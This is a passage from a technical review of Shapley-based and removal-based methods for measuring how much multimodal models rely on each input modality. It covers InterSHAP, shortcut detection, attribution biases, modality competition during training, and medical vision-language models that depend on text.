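InterSHAP first runs the model on every subset of modalities and records the probability of the predicted class. To leave out a modality, it substitutes the same modality from several training cases, one at a time, and averages the resulting probabilities.

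For modalities i and j, and a set S of other modalities that are already present, the interaction is

$$\nabla_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

InterSHAP combines these values over all sets S with Shapley-style weights:

$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{2\,(M-1)!}\,\nabla_{ij}(S)$$

M is the number of modalities. The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction between φ_ij and φ_ji. A modality's own effect, φ_ii, is its Shapley value minus its interaction terms. In the earlier example of scans and notes, interaction makes up a third of the total.

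For a whole dataset, InterSHAP averages each term over the cases, takes the absolute value of the average, and divides the interaction terms by the sum of all terms. The usual SHAP ranking takes absolute values before averaging. Because InterSHAP averages first, opposite effects in different cases can cancel, which Wenderoth and colleagues accept to avoid inflating the score. They also offer a local version that takes absolute values within each case.

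InterSHAP was tested on artificial datasets of 20,000 cases each. Every case had two modalities of about 100 numbers each, and its label was 1 when exactly one of two hidden bits was 1.

| Where the information is | Interaction, exact rule | Interaction, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| All in one modality | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| One bit in each modality | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| The same bits in both modalities | – | 38.6% |
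| Nowhere (random labels) | – | 57.8% |

The first two rows are a strong result, because the correct answers are 0% and 100%. In the third row, interaction accounted for 39% of the network's behaviour, even though either modality alone was enough for an F1 score above 90%. A high interaction share therefore does not show that the network needed to combine the modalities.

The network in the last row could only guess, with an F1 score of about 50%, yet it gave its chosen class an average probability of 80%. The 57.8% describes how the network arrived at those guesses. Wenderoth and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that InterSHAP doesn't depend on performance.

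The test was less conclusive with more than two modalities. When each modality held one bit, the interaction score fell to 88.8% with three modalities and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues note that their task becomes less interactive as modalities are added, because two 1s already determine the answer. If the bits are independent and equally likely, a perfect model would have an interaction score of about 92% with three modalities and 88% with four. The task therefore explains most of the drop with three modalities but only about a third of the drop with four. The networks also learned less well, with F1 scores of 79% and 76%, and Wenderoth and colleagues cannot rule out a fault in InterSHAP.

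InterSHAP has a known limitation because its index covers only pairs of modalities. Suppose three modalities affect the output only when all three are present. Each modality gets a Shapley value of one third of the change. Its two interaction terms are one quarter each, which leaves an individual effect of minus one sixth. After taking absolute values, InterSHAP reports 75% interaction, although no modality has any effect alone.

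Wenderoth and colleagues also applied the method to real data, where the correct answer is not known in advance. A model that identified blood-forming cells from RNA and protein measurements had an overall interaction score of only 1.9%. But for the rarest type, B-cell progenitors, interaction accounted for 0.45 of a 0.52 rise in the predicted probability. These cells made up only 1.4% of the data, so they had little effect on the overall score.

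### Shortcuts that decide a few predictions

Hasić and colleagues planted shortcuts to study rare cases. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to label 2,182 chest X-ray studies as normal or abnormal from the image and the written report. In 6% of the studies, a hospital marker on the image indicated "abnormal". When the marker contradicted the other evidence, the classifier followed the marker 97% of the time.

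CMA gave text 72% of the credit and the image 19% when the marker was absent, but gave text 16% and the image 78% when it was present. If 6% of patients had the marker, text would still rank first on average, by about 68% to 22%. That average would be correct, but it would hide the patients with the marker, whose cases an auditor most needs to see.

To find such cases, CMA compares each prediction's three contributions with those in a reference group and flags unusual combinations. On the X-rays, CMA and InterSHAP both separated shortcut cases from ordinary ones perfectly, with an AUROC (the AUC used earlier) of 1.000. KernelSHAP reached 0.655, and MM-SHAP reached 0.360, which is worse than chance. But each group had at most ten test cases, so the perfect scores are based on very little data. CMA also depends on the shortcut being unusual, because if most patients had the marker, relying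 on it would look normal.

### The watermark study

In all the successful tests above, a method had to identify a whole modality. Gradient SHAP and similar methods are more often used on individual pixels, where Clark and colleagues found a serious problem.

Clark and colleagues set out to test a well-known 2019 demonstration in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark, which seemed to show that a network was using it to recognise horses. They collected 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and trained networks in three settings. In the first, 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it gave no information about the animal. In the third, no training picture had a watermark.

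They then measured how much importance fell on the watermark's area in the same test pictures with and without the watermark, relative to the average over the whole picture. A score of 1 means average importance. The table gives the results for Gradient SHAP and the accuracy, measured by AUROC.

| Training pictures | AUROC, watermark linked to animal | AUROC, watermark not linked | Importance with watermark | Importance without |
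|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Watermark equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The first group of networks had learned to use the watermark, since their accuracy fell 13 points when it no longer indicated the answer. The second group's accuracy did not fall. Yet Gradient SHAP gave the watermark nearly the same importance in both groups, and gave it the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

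Across the five attribution methods, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in its importance. When Clark and colleagues compared the first two settings, whether the networks had learned a link between watermark and animal explained at most 3%. For Gradient SHAP, presence explained 63% and learning 2%. The share for learning is low partly because half the pictures in the comparison have no watermark, which adds variation that the training setting could not explain. But presence also had the larger effect on the averages in the table. Adding the watermark raised its importance by about 0.7, while learning the link raised it by less than 0.2.

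An edge-detection filter that uses no information from any network gave the watermark a score of about 1.7. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to conspicuous features of the picture. For Gradient SHAP, the choice of reference offers a more specific explanation. The reference was a black picture, with every pixel set to zero. In a linear model, a SHAP value is the weight times the input's difference from the reference, so bright pixels get SHAP values of larger magnitude than dark pixels with the same weight, and the watermark was bright.

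They tested something close to this by reversing the colour encoding, so that zero meant white, and retraining the networks. The pictures looked the same and accuracy hardly changed, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Its explanation therefore depended on how the colours were numbered, which makes it poor evidence of what the networks had learned.

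A second experiment replaced the watermark with the lightness of whole pictures. Networks that had learned to associate dark pictures with animals and light ones with vehicles had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when the association disappeared. Gradient SHAP again gave more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had been trained.

The watermark may affect the output of all three groups of networks, since it covers part of the animal and may well disrupt a network that has never seen one. The study can't settle this, because it compares importance with the training setting and not with how far the watermark moved each network's output. It also uses absolute values, which discard the direction of the effect. A learned clue should push the output consistently towards "dog", whereas a disturbance might push it both ways, so the signed sum over the watermarked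 area could have distinguished the two. Gradient SHAP could therefore be partly right about the networks, but it still fails as a detector of learned clues in the form that Clark and colleagues tested.

### An older bias in random forests

In *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, Loecher (2023) had already shown a different bias in models built from decision trees. Loecher simulated 120 cases with five inputs, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the inputs was related to the outcome, so an ideal measure would have scored them equally. Over 100 repetitions, SHAP consistently gave higher scores to the inputs with more distinct values.

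This happens because a tree can split the data in more places on an input with many values, and some of those splits will fit the noise by chance. The useless inputs still distorted the ranking when Loecher gave the two-category input a modest effect, which moved the probability of the outcome from 35% to 65%.

As a remedy, Loecher splits the data in half and trains a forest on each half, so each case is used to train only one of the forests. If an input is informative, its SHAP values from the two forests should agree. In one simulation, one set of values explained 91% of the variation in the other for the informative input, and 5% or less for each of the rest. For each input, Loecher fits a line between the two sets and multiplies the SHAP values by its slope, which shrinks the values of uninformative inputs towards zero.

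In a larger test with 50 inputs, five of them relevant, ordinary SHAP scores separated relevant from irrelevant inputs with an AUC of 0.66, and the corrected scores reached 0.89. Permutation importance, which is based on accuracy, was no better than ordinary SHAP, with an AUC of 0.65.

Loecher adds that this is a bias only if the goal is to learn about the data. The forest does split more often on inputs with many values, so a SHAP chart that ranks them first describes the forest correctly, as in the overfitting example. In a clinical forest, the bias would probably raise the rank of continuous measurements, such as brain volumes, and lower the rank of inputs with few values, such as a count of risk genes.

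### How far the findings carry over to clinical rankings

Planted tasks are much simpler than clinical ones. In Hasić and colleagues' main test, one modality contains the whole answer and the other contains none of it. A hospital's scans, notes and blood tests usually overlap, and a model may rely on one only somewhat more than another, say 60 to 40. If a method fails the simple test, there is little reason to trust it on clinical tasks, at least for similar models. Passing is weaker evidence that the method will work on clinical tasks, because the test lacks redundancy and suppression, which caused most of the problems in the worked calculations.

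The failures of MM-SHAP and KernelSHAP may not apply to clinical models either. Both methods had to mask pieces of an input to a large language model. Many clinical models use decision trees to combine a few dozen numbers. TreeSHAP is exact for decision trees, so it avoids the estimation errors that may have caused those failures. Loecher's bias is the more relevant risk for these models, particularly with few patients.

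Clark and colleagues compared regions within one picture, but the reference problem can also affect a comparison of modalities. Suppose a model reads clinical values standardised to a mean of zero and scan pixels with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A reference of zero is the average patient for the clinical values but a black image for the scan. In a linear model, the average absolute SHAP value of a pixel would be about six times as large with this reference as with the average scan. The sum of the pixels' absolute SHAP values would grow by the same factor, although the model and its predictions had not changed.

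Clark and colleagues also warn that lesions often stand out from healthy tissue. A method that only highlights conspicuous regions would therefore appear to have found the disease, and it could score better than it should in tests that insert artificial lesions.

In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) built an experiment with a known answer from a real clinical task. Kamalov took 307 patients with mild cognitive impairment and complete records, trained models to predict who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years, and then hid some of the scans, spinal-fluid tests and genetic results. A hidden result gives the model no information about the patient, so one might expect it to receive no credit.

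Even with whole modalities as players and exact Shapley values, the hidden tests received between 12% and 23% of the total credit, depending on how the model handled missing data. When all four were hidden, the range was 28% to 45%. Filling the gaps with average values reduced the credit to exactly zero only when the reference was the same set of averages, because the substituted values and the reference were then identical. With other patients as the reference, hidden tests in the same models received 18% of the credit.

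This credit may be right about the model, since an average value substituted for a patient's own result can still change the output. But a doctor who sees amyloid PET near the top of a chart will assume the patient had the scan. PET received more of this credit than any other hidden test, and half of the 763 patients in Kamalov's wider group had never had one.

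## Training experiments in which the model does rely on the weaker modality

A weaker modality can also rank first because the model relies on it. In that case the SHAP values are correct and the problem lies in the training. The usual explanation is modality competition. When a model trains on several modalities at once, the one that reduces the error fastest leaves little error from which the model can learn to use the others. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) quotes a 2022 theory paper in which Yu Huang and colleagues argue that a jointly trained network will learn to use only some of its modalities.

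### How one modality takes over

Suppose a model recognises emotions in video clips. One network, the audio encoder, processes the sound, and another, the video encoder, processes the pictures. The model adds up their outputs and turns the sum into a probability for each emotion. This design is called late fusion. At each training step, the video encoder's weights θ_v change in proportion to the gradient

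$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_v}=\left(\frac{\partial f_v}{\partial\theta_v}\right)^{\!\top}(p-y)$$

where L is the standard classification loss, f_v is the video encoder's output, p contains the model's probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct emotion and 0 for the others. The audio encoder's gradient has the same last factor, p − y, which is the error of the whole model.

At first this error is large, and both encoders learn. If the audio encoder learns faster, the model soon gets the training clips right from the sound. The error then shrinks for both encoders, even though the video encoder has learned little. A network trained only on the video would still make mistakes at this point, so it would keep improving.

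A model can rely mostly on one input even when either would fit the training data perfectly. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, equally often, and in the training clips the audio input is always three times the label while the video input equals the label. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and adjusts the weights from zero to reduce the squared error. Each step changes the audio weight three times as much as the video weight, and the audio input is also three times as large, so audio contributes nine times as much to the output. Training stops when the contributions add up to the label, with 90% from audio and 10% from video.

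Suppose that on new clips the audio has the correct sign 65% of the time and the video 90%. The model follows the audio whenever they disagree, so it is right 65% of the time, 25 points below a model that uses only video. Its SHAP scores, 0.9 for audio and 0.1 for video, correctly reflect how much it relies on each. The audio carries information, unlike the noise input in the overfitting example, but in the training clips it looks as reliable as the video.

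In this linear model, the video part has a small weight but still points in the right direction. A deep encoder that stops learning early may never learn the useful features.

### Emotion recognition from sound and pictures

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, measured such a case on CREMA-D, a set of clips in which actors express one of six emotions. They compared ordinary joint training with a method that slows the training of whichever encoder is learning faster.

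| Accuracy (%) | Audio | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 62.6 | 75.9 | – |
| Inside the ordinary joint model | 57.1 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| Inside the rebalanced joint model | 48.6 | 57.9 | 78.5 |

The video-only model outperforms the audio-only model by 13 points. In the joint model, the video part is right only 23% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The joint model does slightly worse than the audio-only model.

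Li and colleagues didn't report mean absolute SHAP values, but audio would very probably rank first. The model adds the two encoders' outputs, so if the video outputs were usually larger, they would lower its accuracy towards 23%.

To score audio inside the joint model, they calculate a response similar to a Shapley value, with zeros in place of the missing modality:

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12\bigl[f(a,v)-f(0,v)+f(a,0)\bigr]$$

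In late fusion, this is just the audio encoder's own output plus a constant. The method then computes s_a, the average log-probability that this response gives to the correct answer, and does the same for video. The size of the audio encoder's next step is multiplied by

$$\kappa_a=\exp\bigl[-\alpha\,(e^{s_a-s_v}-e^{\hat s_a-\hat s_v})\bigr]$$

where ŝ is a running average and α sets the strength of the correction. If audio's lead grows beyond its running average, κ_a falls below 1 and the audio encoder learns more slowly. The method doesn't force the modalities to contribute equally.

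Most of the 17-point improvement only brought the model level with a video-only model, which the rebalanced model beats by just 2.6 points.

Li and colleagues also tested the encoders without Shapley values, by measuring how well a linear formula could reproduce the outputs of the separate audio and video models from the joint model's internal features. Before the correction, the features explained 24% of the variation in the video model's outputs and 54% in the audio model's. After the correction, the video figure was 49% and the audio figure was 34%. This supports the diagnosis that the ordinary joint model had learned little of the useful information in the video.

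Their Shapley-based accuracies are harder to interpret when the network mixes the modalities earlier. In that version, the rebalanced model's audio score was 76.5%, although a separate audio model reached only 61.3%. The formula gives audio half of its interaction with video, so the audio score probably includes some information from the video.

Competition can also favour the stronger modality. On AV-MNIST, which combines degraded images of digits with sound, images were stronger alone, at 65% against 40%, and they also dominated the joint model. The audio part was barely better than guessing for about the first nine passes through the data, and only then began to improve. Li and colleagues found no correlation across their datasets between how informative a modality was and how much competition held it back. A modality's rank in a jointly trained model is therefore poor evidence of how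 strong it is alone.

### Later methods

In *Modality-Aware SAM*, Rajoli, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a smaller version of the same reversal on CREMA-D. Video was more accurate than audio when each modality had its own model (60% against 52%), but less accurate inside the joint model (44% against 56%). In their comparison, the 2023 method raised accuracy from 61.2% to 64.7%, far below the 78.5% in the original paper. Differences in clip preparation may explain the gap, since their video-only model was also about 16 points less accurate than the original paper's.

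M-SAM protects what the model learns from the dominant modality instead of slowing that learning. It builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which temporarily shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the loss and updates them using the gradient at that point. This steers training towards weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. M-SAM uses Shapley values to find the dominant modality in each batch and applies SAM only to that modality's share of the loss. Training on the other modality can then change the shared weights with less risk of damaging what the model has learned from the dominant one.

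M-SAM raised accuracy to 68.6%, but audio still scored higher than video within the model (62.8% against 53.2%). A more accurate model can therefore still rely more on the weaker modality.

*Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation* (Wei, Feng and colleagues) values each modality separately for each clip. A set of modalities scores one point per modality if the model gets the clip right from that set alone, and zero otherwise. If the model is right from the sound alone and from both together, but not from the pictures alone, the Shapley values are (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for sound and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for pictures. Both modalities get 1 if either is enough by itself, or if the model needs the two together.

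After a warm-up period, the method gives extra training to any modality that scores below 1 on a clip, with the other modality set to zero. On Kinetics Sounds, a set of 19,000 clips of 31 kinds of action, sound dominated the ordinary model's predictions. The extra training narrowed the gap between the two modalities' average contributions and raised accuracy from 62.3% to 66.9%. The ordinary model evidently underused the pictures, though this doesn't establish that they were the stronger modality.

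Scoring single clips also shows that a model can rely on different modalities for clips of the same activity, which an average can hide. The model relied on the sound in a motorcycling clip where the motorcycle is hard to see, but on the pictures in another where the wheel is clearly visible. Wei and colleagues built a dataset in which neither modality dominates overall, and three of the five earlier rebalancing methods they tried made the model slightly worse on it.

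In the medical example from *ShapKO*, by contrast, the dominant modality was also the most predictive. The prostate-cancer model reads three types of MRI scan. When the ordinary model received only one type, its AUC was highest with diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI), at 0.773. Hiding the more valuable scan types more often during training raised the DWI-only AUC to 0.842 and the AUC with all three types from 0.831 to 0.887.

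With 0.5 as the AUC for no input, the reported results imply that DWI's share of the Shapley credit rose from 47% to 53% after the correction, which did not make the modalities more equal. Hiding DWI more often during training apparently made the model better at using it when it was present, perhaps because the other encoders had also improved.

### When Shapley scores both diagnose and steer

All four methods use Shapley-type scores to decide how to train the model, so the same scores are weak evidence that the training worked. If a method gives extra training to whichever modality has a low score, a narrower gap in scores shows that the method reached its target, but not that the scores measured reliance correctly.

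Accuracy on new data is better evidence, but it can rise for other reasons. Three of the papers include a control that changes training in a similar way but doesn't use Shapley values to choose between modalities.

| Data | Ordinary training | Control | Shapley-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics Sounds, accuracy | 62.3% | 64.7% (extra training on randomly chosen modalities) | 66.9% |
| CREMA-D, accuracy | 61.2% | 66.3% (ordinary SAM) | 68.6% |
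| Prostate MRI, AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 (fixed hiding rates) | 0.887 |

The control achieved about half of the gain on Kinetics Sounds and 70% of it on CREMA-D, but only 16% on the prostate scans. The 16% figure is uncertain because the prostate results varied by about 0.03 between test folds.

Wei and colleagues also tested the reverse of their rule, giving the extra training to the modality with the higher score. Accuracy fell to 59.0%, lower than with ordinary training, so the scores were useful for choosing which modality to train more on that dataset. They weren't indispensable, though, because an older method called G-Blending, which is guided by separately trained single-modality classifiers, reached 66.2%.

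The successful methods also treat a dominant modality in opposite ways. The 2023 method slows it down and *ShapKO* hides it, whereas M-SAM protects it. Because opposite treatments can both improve accuracy, a gain in accuracy can't confirm a particular theory of how dominance affects a model.

### Speech recognition in heavy noise

Audio-visual speech recognisers transcribe speech from sound and lip movements. Since noise degrades only the sound, a good system should rely more on lip movements as noise increases. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) tested six such systems by summing the absolute Shapley values of the audio and video features for each piece of text produced.

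On a set of TED talks, audio received 63% to 73% of the credit in most systems when the speech was clean. At −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech, its share was still 39% to 46%. In one system, Auto-AVSR, audio received about 57% at every noise level. In another, Whisper-Flamingo, audio received 95% of the credit on clean BBC recordings and 88% in the heaviest noise.

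Cappellazzo and colleagues call this a persistent audio bias. For most of the systems, the evidence is weaker than that phrase implies, because audio's share in heavy noise is 39% to 46%, so video ranks first. It is also unclear what the right share would be, since that depends on how much speech can still be recovered from the sound. As with MM-SHAP, random errors in the estimates may also pull the shares towards 50%.

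Those errors can't explain Whisper-Flamingo's 88%. Its video encoder received its final training on the TED talks, not the BBC recordings, so audio may have been the better modality for that model, even in noise.

A removal test on clean speech offers more direct evidence of undertrained video encoders. The systems made about as many errors without the video, but most made ten to a hundred times as many without the sound. Without sound, four systems that had trained only on sound and video together failed almost completely, while two that had also trained on silent lip-reading did better. The two groups differ in other ways, but this result would fit with joint training having given the video encoders too weak a training signal.

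### Medical models that rely on text

Text often dominates in vision-language models, which read images and text together. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several of these models could tell if chest X-rays were normal, using 1,000 X-rays with accompanying text. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with both inputs. Its accuracy fell to 18% when the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, but only to 82% when the image came from such a patient.

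These two results reflect the same behaviour. In both tests, the image supports one answer and the text supports the other, and the tests differ only in which answer counts as correct. GPT-5 followed the text in about 82% of these conflicts.

A ranking that put text first would be right about GPT-5, but text was its stronger modality, with 83% accuracy from the text alone and 67% from the image alone. Relying on text was sensible on this dataset, but it becomes dangerous when a patient's text is wrong or out of date. Some models also responded to irrelevant text. Five unrelated reports, on subjects such as a knee X-ray, lowered LLaVA 1.5's accuracy from 79% to 66%, but GPT-5's only from 86% to 84%.

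*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests models on whether an X-ray shows a particular finding. The image is clearly the stronger modality in these tests, because the wording of the questions contains no information about the patient. The researchers replaced each X-ray with another patient's, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite.

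LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whichever X-ray it received, so it neglected the stronger modality, the image, but didn't usefully rely on the text either. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15% of its correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label, and 14% when the replacement had the same label. The image therefore affected its answers, but the image's label made almost no difference. SHAP could correctly credit the image with that effect.

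Three other multimodal models did use the image, but none beat a simple classifier that received only the X-ray, which averaged 68.5% over cases with and without the finding.

Text reliance also varies with the task. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), models generally did better on exam questions without the image than without the question text. *SurgCheck* (2026) reports that the wording of questions about surgical actions and their targets let a model answer without using the image, whereas some questions about anatomy required it. The small models in *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) all lost accuracy without images, by 19.6 points for one and 6.9 for another. Two fell below the 25% expected from guessing because they defaulted to one answer position, so the size of the drop partly reflects how a model behaves when the image is missing.

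### Telling neglect from an attribution error

Pollard and Wray found that video received less than an equal Shapley share in five of six video-language models. The shares alone can't show whether those models make little use of the video or the method understates its contribution. Three further measurements can help when a strong modality ranks low.

| Measurement | The model neglects it | SHAP gives it too little credit |
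|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a model trained on it alone | High | High |
| Accuracy of a simple classifier on its encoder's output, with the encoder taken from the fusion model | Low | Usually high |
| Change in the fusion model's output when another case's data replace it | Small | Large |

The replacement should come from a case with a different correct answer, because a model that uses the modality properly may give the same output for two similar patients. Testing replacements with the same correct answer, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, can also show whether the output depends on the relevant information or changes whenever the input does.

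The first two measurements on CREMA-D fit the pattern of neglect. GPT-5's greater reliance on text does not, because the image was the less accurate modality. Input×Gradient ranks the image above the text in the text-driven classifier, which looks like an attribution error.

A model can appear to neglect a modality that is merely redundant. If notes and scans contain the same information, the model may learn to use only the notes, so the scan encoder stays undertrained and changing the scan barely affects the output. But the full model should then be about as accurate as one trained on scans alone. On CREMA-D, the joint model was 15 points less accurate than a model trained on video alone, which redundancy cannot explain.

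## Removing and restoring modalities in trained models

If a SHAP ranking correctly places the notes first, removing the notes should change the model's output more than removing the scans. Anyone who can run the model can test this directly, and researchers do so in several ways.

| Test | What one does | What one records |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Replace an input, or part of it, with a fixed value such as zero | Change in the output |
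| Permutation | Replace an input with the same input from a random other case | Change in accuracy |
| Performance-based Shapley value | Withhold every combination of modalities | Average change in accuracy |
| Deletion or retention curve | Remove inputs in ranked order, or keep only the top ones | Output after each step |
| Retraining | Train a new model without the modality | Change in accuracy |

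Every test except retraining uses the existing trained model, which requires a replacement for the withheld input. The results therefore depend on the replacement, as SHAP values do.

### Occlusion

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, used occlusion to compare modalities in medical models. They divided each modality into parts, such as image patches, words or table entries, and hid one part at a time. Modality i's share is

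$$m_i=\frac{\sum_l d_{i,l}}{\sum_j\sum_l d_{j,l}}$$

where d_{i,l} is the average absolute change in the output when one hides part l of modality i. The formula does not use the true outcomes, so like SHAP it measures reliance.

In two of their models, the modality with the larger share was the weaker one alone:

| Task | Image share | Images alone | Text or clinical data alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
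| Chest disease from X-rays and reports (AUC) | 59% | 0.677 | 0.921 | 0.892 |
| Relapse of head and neck cancer from scans and clinical data (concordance index) | 0% | 0.678 | 0.572 | 0.605 |

Both fusion models also did worse than the better modality alone. This suggests that the shares describe the models accurately and that the problem was in training, as it was on CREMA-D. The cancer result is less certain because the test set had only 89 patients.

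A modality's share depends on how many parts it has, because the share is calculated by adding up absolute changes, as with the absolute sum of SHAP values. The X-rays had 196 patches, and each word of a report was one part. But the number of patches can't fully explain their 59% share, because the same patches had a share of only 2% in a model with a different image encoder.

Hiding one part at a time can also miss information that several parts repeat. If two patches both show the edge of a tumour, hiding either one alone may hardly change the output. For the cancer scans, Gapp and colleagues had to use blocks covering an eighth of the image to hide enough of the tumour.

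The size of the mask can also change a ranking. *APOEFormer* (Nguyen, Woods and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether 23 people carried APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. When whole brain regions were masked, white matter dominated the ranking because its regions are large. The ranking shifted towards the cortex when the mask covered an equal-sized piece of each region instead.

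Nguyen and colleagues set blood test values to zero one at a time, in their original units. A haemoglobin level of zero is roughly ten standard deviations below normal, whereas an eosinophil count of zero is only one or two below. Haemoglobin could therefore rank higher just because its replacement is more extreme. No living patient has a haemoglobin level of zero, so the model's response to it is weak evidence of how the model treats real patients.

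### Permutation and the Perceptual Score

Permutation avoids impossible values because every replacement comes from a real case. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, applied it to whole modalities:

$$P_i=\frac{1}{Z}\bigl[\text{accuracy with all inputs}-\text{accuracy with modality } i \text{ from a random case}\bigr]$$

They offer two choices for Z. To compare tasks, they divide by the most a model could gain over always giving the most common answer. To compare models of different accuracy on one task, they divide by the model's own accuracy.

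LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, had an accuracy of 69.0%. Replacing the picture with a random one lowered this to 36.5%, and replacing the question with a random one lowered it to 27.4%. Dividing each drop by 69.0% gives scores of 47% for the picture and 60% for the question. But always giving the most common answer would be right 31.4% of the time, so a random question is worse than no question. Part of the drop comes from misleading information that the replacement adds.

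The test also exposed a shortcut that wasn't visible from accuracy alone. A model called CSS did well on a version of the task meant to prevent guessing from the question, but it answered yes/no questions almost as accurately with a random picture (82.5%) as with the correct one (83.1%). Gat and colleagues suspected that CSS had benefited from a change in the proportions of "yes" and "no" in its training examples, so they trained an older model, LMH, with the changed answers but the original pictures and questions. LMH's overall accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to CSS's 57.9%.

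Reliance on a modality can also vary with the quality of the others. In a crowd-counting task, the score for sound rose from 9% with clear pictures to a reported 24% with poor ones. However, the accuracies reported for the poor pictures imply a score of about 14%, so the increase may be smaller than reported.

A random replacement sometimes has the same label as the original, which lowers the score. Hu and colleagues therefore separated replacements by label in their Twitter data, which have three equally common sentiment labels. Replacing the text with a post of the same sentiment had almost no effect, while replacing it with a post of a different sentiment gave a score of 97%. Random replacement gave 65%, about two thirds of that, because a third of random replacements share the original's label.

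### Redundancy and performance-based Shapley values

Gat and colleagues tested one model that holds a conversation about a picture. When they replaced its captions with captions from other pictures, its performance did not drop. They suggest that the caption is redundant, which is plausible because the picture and the earlier conversation contain much of the same information. However, a model that had never learned to use captions would give the same result.

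Removing one modality at a time can make two useful modalities look worthless. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with scans and notes, 90% with either alone, and 50% with neither. Removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. Shapley values based on accuracy give each modality 20 points, the average of the 40 points it adds when it is added first and the zero it adds when it is added second.

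SHAPE and SAGE both make this kind of calculation. SHAPE also reports the interaction, which here is 90 − 90 − 90 + 50 = −40 points. A negative interaction means the modalities overlap, which neither removal loss could show alone.

An input can score low under these methods even if the model uses it. On a sentiment task with speech and transcripts, Hu and colleagues' model was right 80% of the time, but the text's SHAPE score was only 11%. Always guessing the most common label was right 71% of the time, so there was little additional accuracy to divide between speech and text.

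### Deletion and retention curves

A deletion curve tests a whole ranking by removing the top-ranked input, then the next, and so on, and recording the output at each step. If the ranking is accurate for the model, the output should change faster than when inputs are removed in random order. A retention curve instead keeps only the top-ranked inputs.

In *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts sentiment from words, voice and face. They hid each position in the recording one at a time and ranked the positions by how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Removing positions in this order lowered the probability much faster than removing them at random, with an area under the curve of 0.137 for the ranked order and 0.024 for the random order. This is a fairly easy test to pass,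 since the ranking came from the same kind of removal, but it does show that the effects of hiding single positions remained a useful guide when many were removed together.

For the retention curve, Kong and colleagues kept only the top-ranked positions, and the probability of the predicted class was on average higher than with the full recording. This is probably because the ranking puts evidence for the prediction at the top and evidence against it at the bottom, so keeping only the top removes the opposing evidence. They conclude that retention does not show that the top positions are sufficient for the original output.

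Both curves measure the model's output, so a ranking can pass even if most predictions are wrong. The ranking also depends on which output is being explained. Kong and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for the three modalities and found that text contributed most to the predicted class in 94% of recordings, but to the predicted strength of sentiment in only 77%.

Their work also shows how a removal test can leave information behind. The language model BERT computes each word's representation from the whole sentence, so hiding one word's representation leaves traces of that word in the representations of its neighbours. The sentiment model had an F1 score of 0.634 on complete validation data and 0.639 after they hid 40% of one or more modalities, which suggests that the missing data did not matter. When they deleted the words before BERT processed the text, the score fell to 0.607.

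### Retraining without a modality

Retraining needs no replacement, but it measures something different. Hu and colleagues' results show how large the difference can be. They used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and treated the two sentences in each pair as separate modalities. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

The best model trained on both sentences was right 85% of the time. Its SHAPE scores imply that it was right only about 41% of the time with the first sentence blanked out. A model trained on the second sentence alone reached 66%. Blanking out the first sentence therefore lowers accuracy by about 44 points, but retraining without it lowers accuracy by only 19. The joint model had learned to compare the sentences and performed poorly when the first was blank, while the retrained model could learn clues in the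 second sentence's wording.

*Lluna* reports a similar problem with combinations of pretrained models. When some modalities were missing, the combined predictor could be less accurate than a single-modality model that still had its full input. The drop in performance after removing a modality can therefore reflect the model's poor handling of missing inputs as well as the lost information.

The two tests can also give different results on whether a modality is useful at all. On SocialIQ, a model judges whether an answer to a question about a video is correct. Gat and colleagues' model was right 67.4% of the time, and its accuracy fell by 3.0 points when they shuffled the videos, 2.2 when they shuffled the questions, and 10.3 when they shuffled the answers. The 3.0-point drop suggests that the video helped a little. But a new model that received only the answers was right 68.7% of the time,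 so leaving out the video and the question did not reduce accuracy.

Correct answers in this dataset tended to sound positive, and a ready-made sentiment classifier scored 66.7% without any training on the task. The shuffling test correctly showed that the first model relied slightly on the video, but that model did no better than one that never received video.

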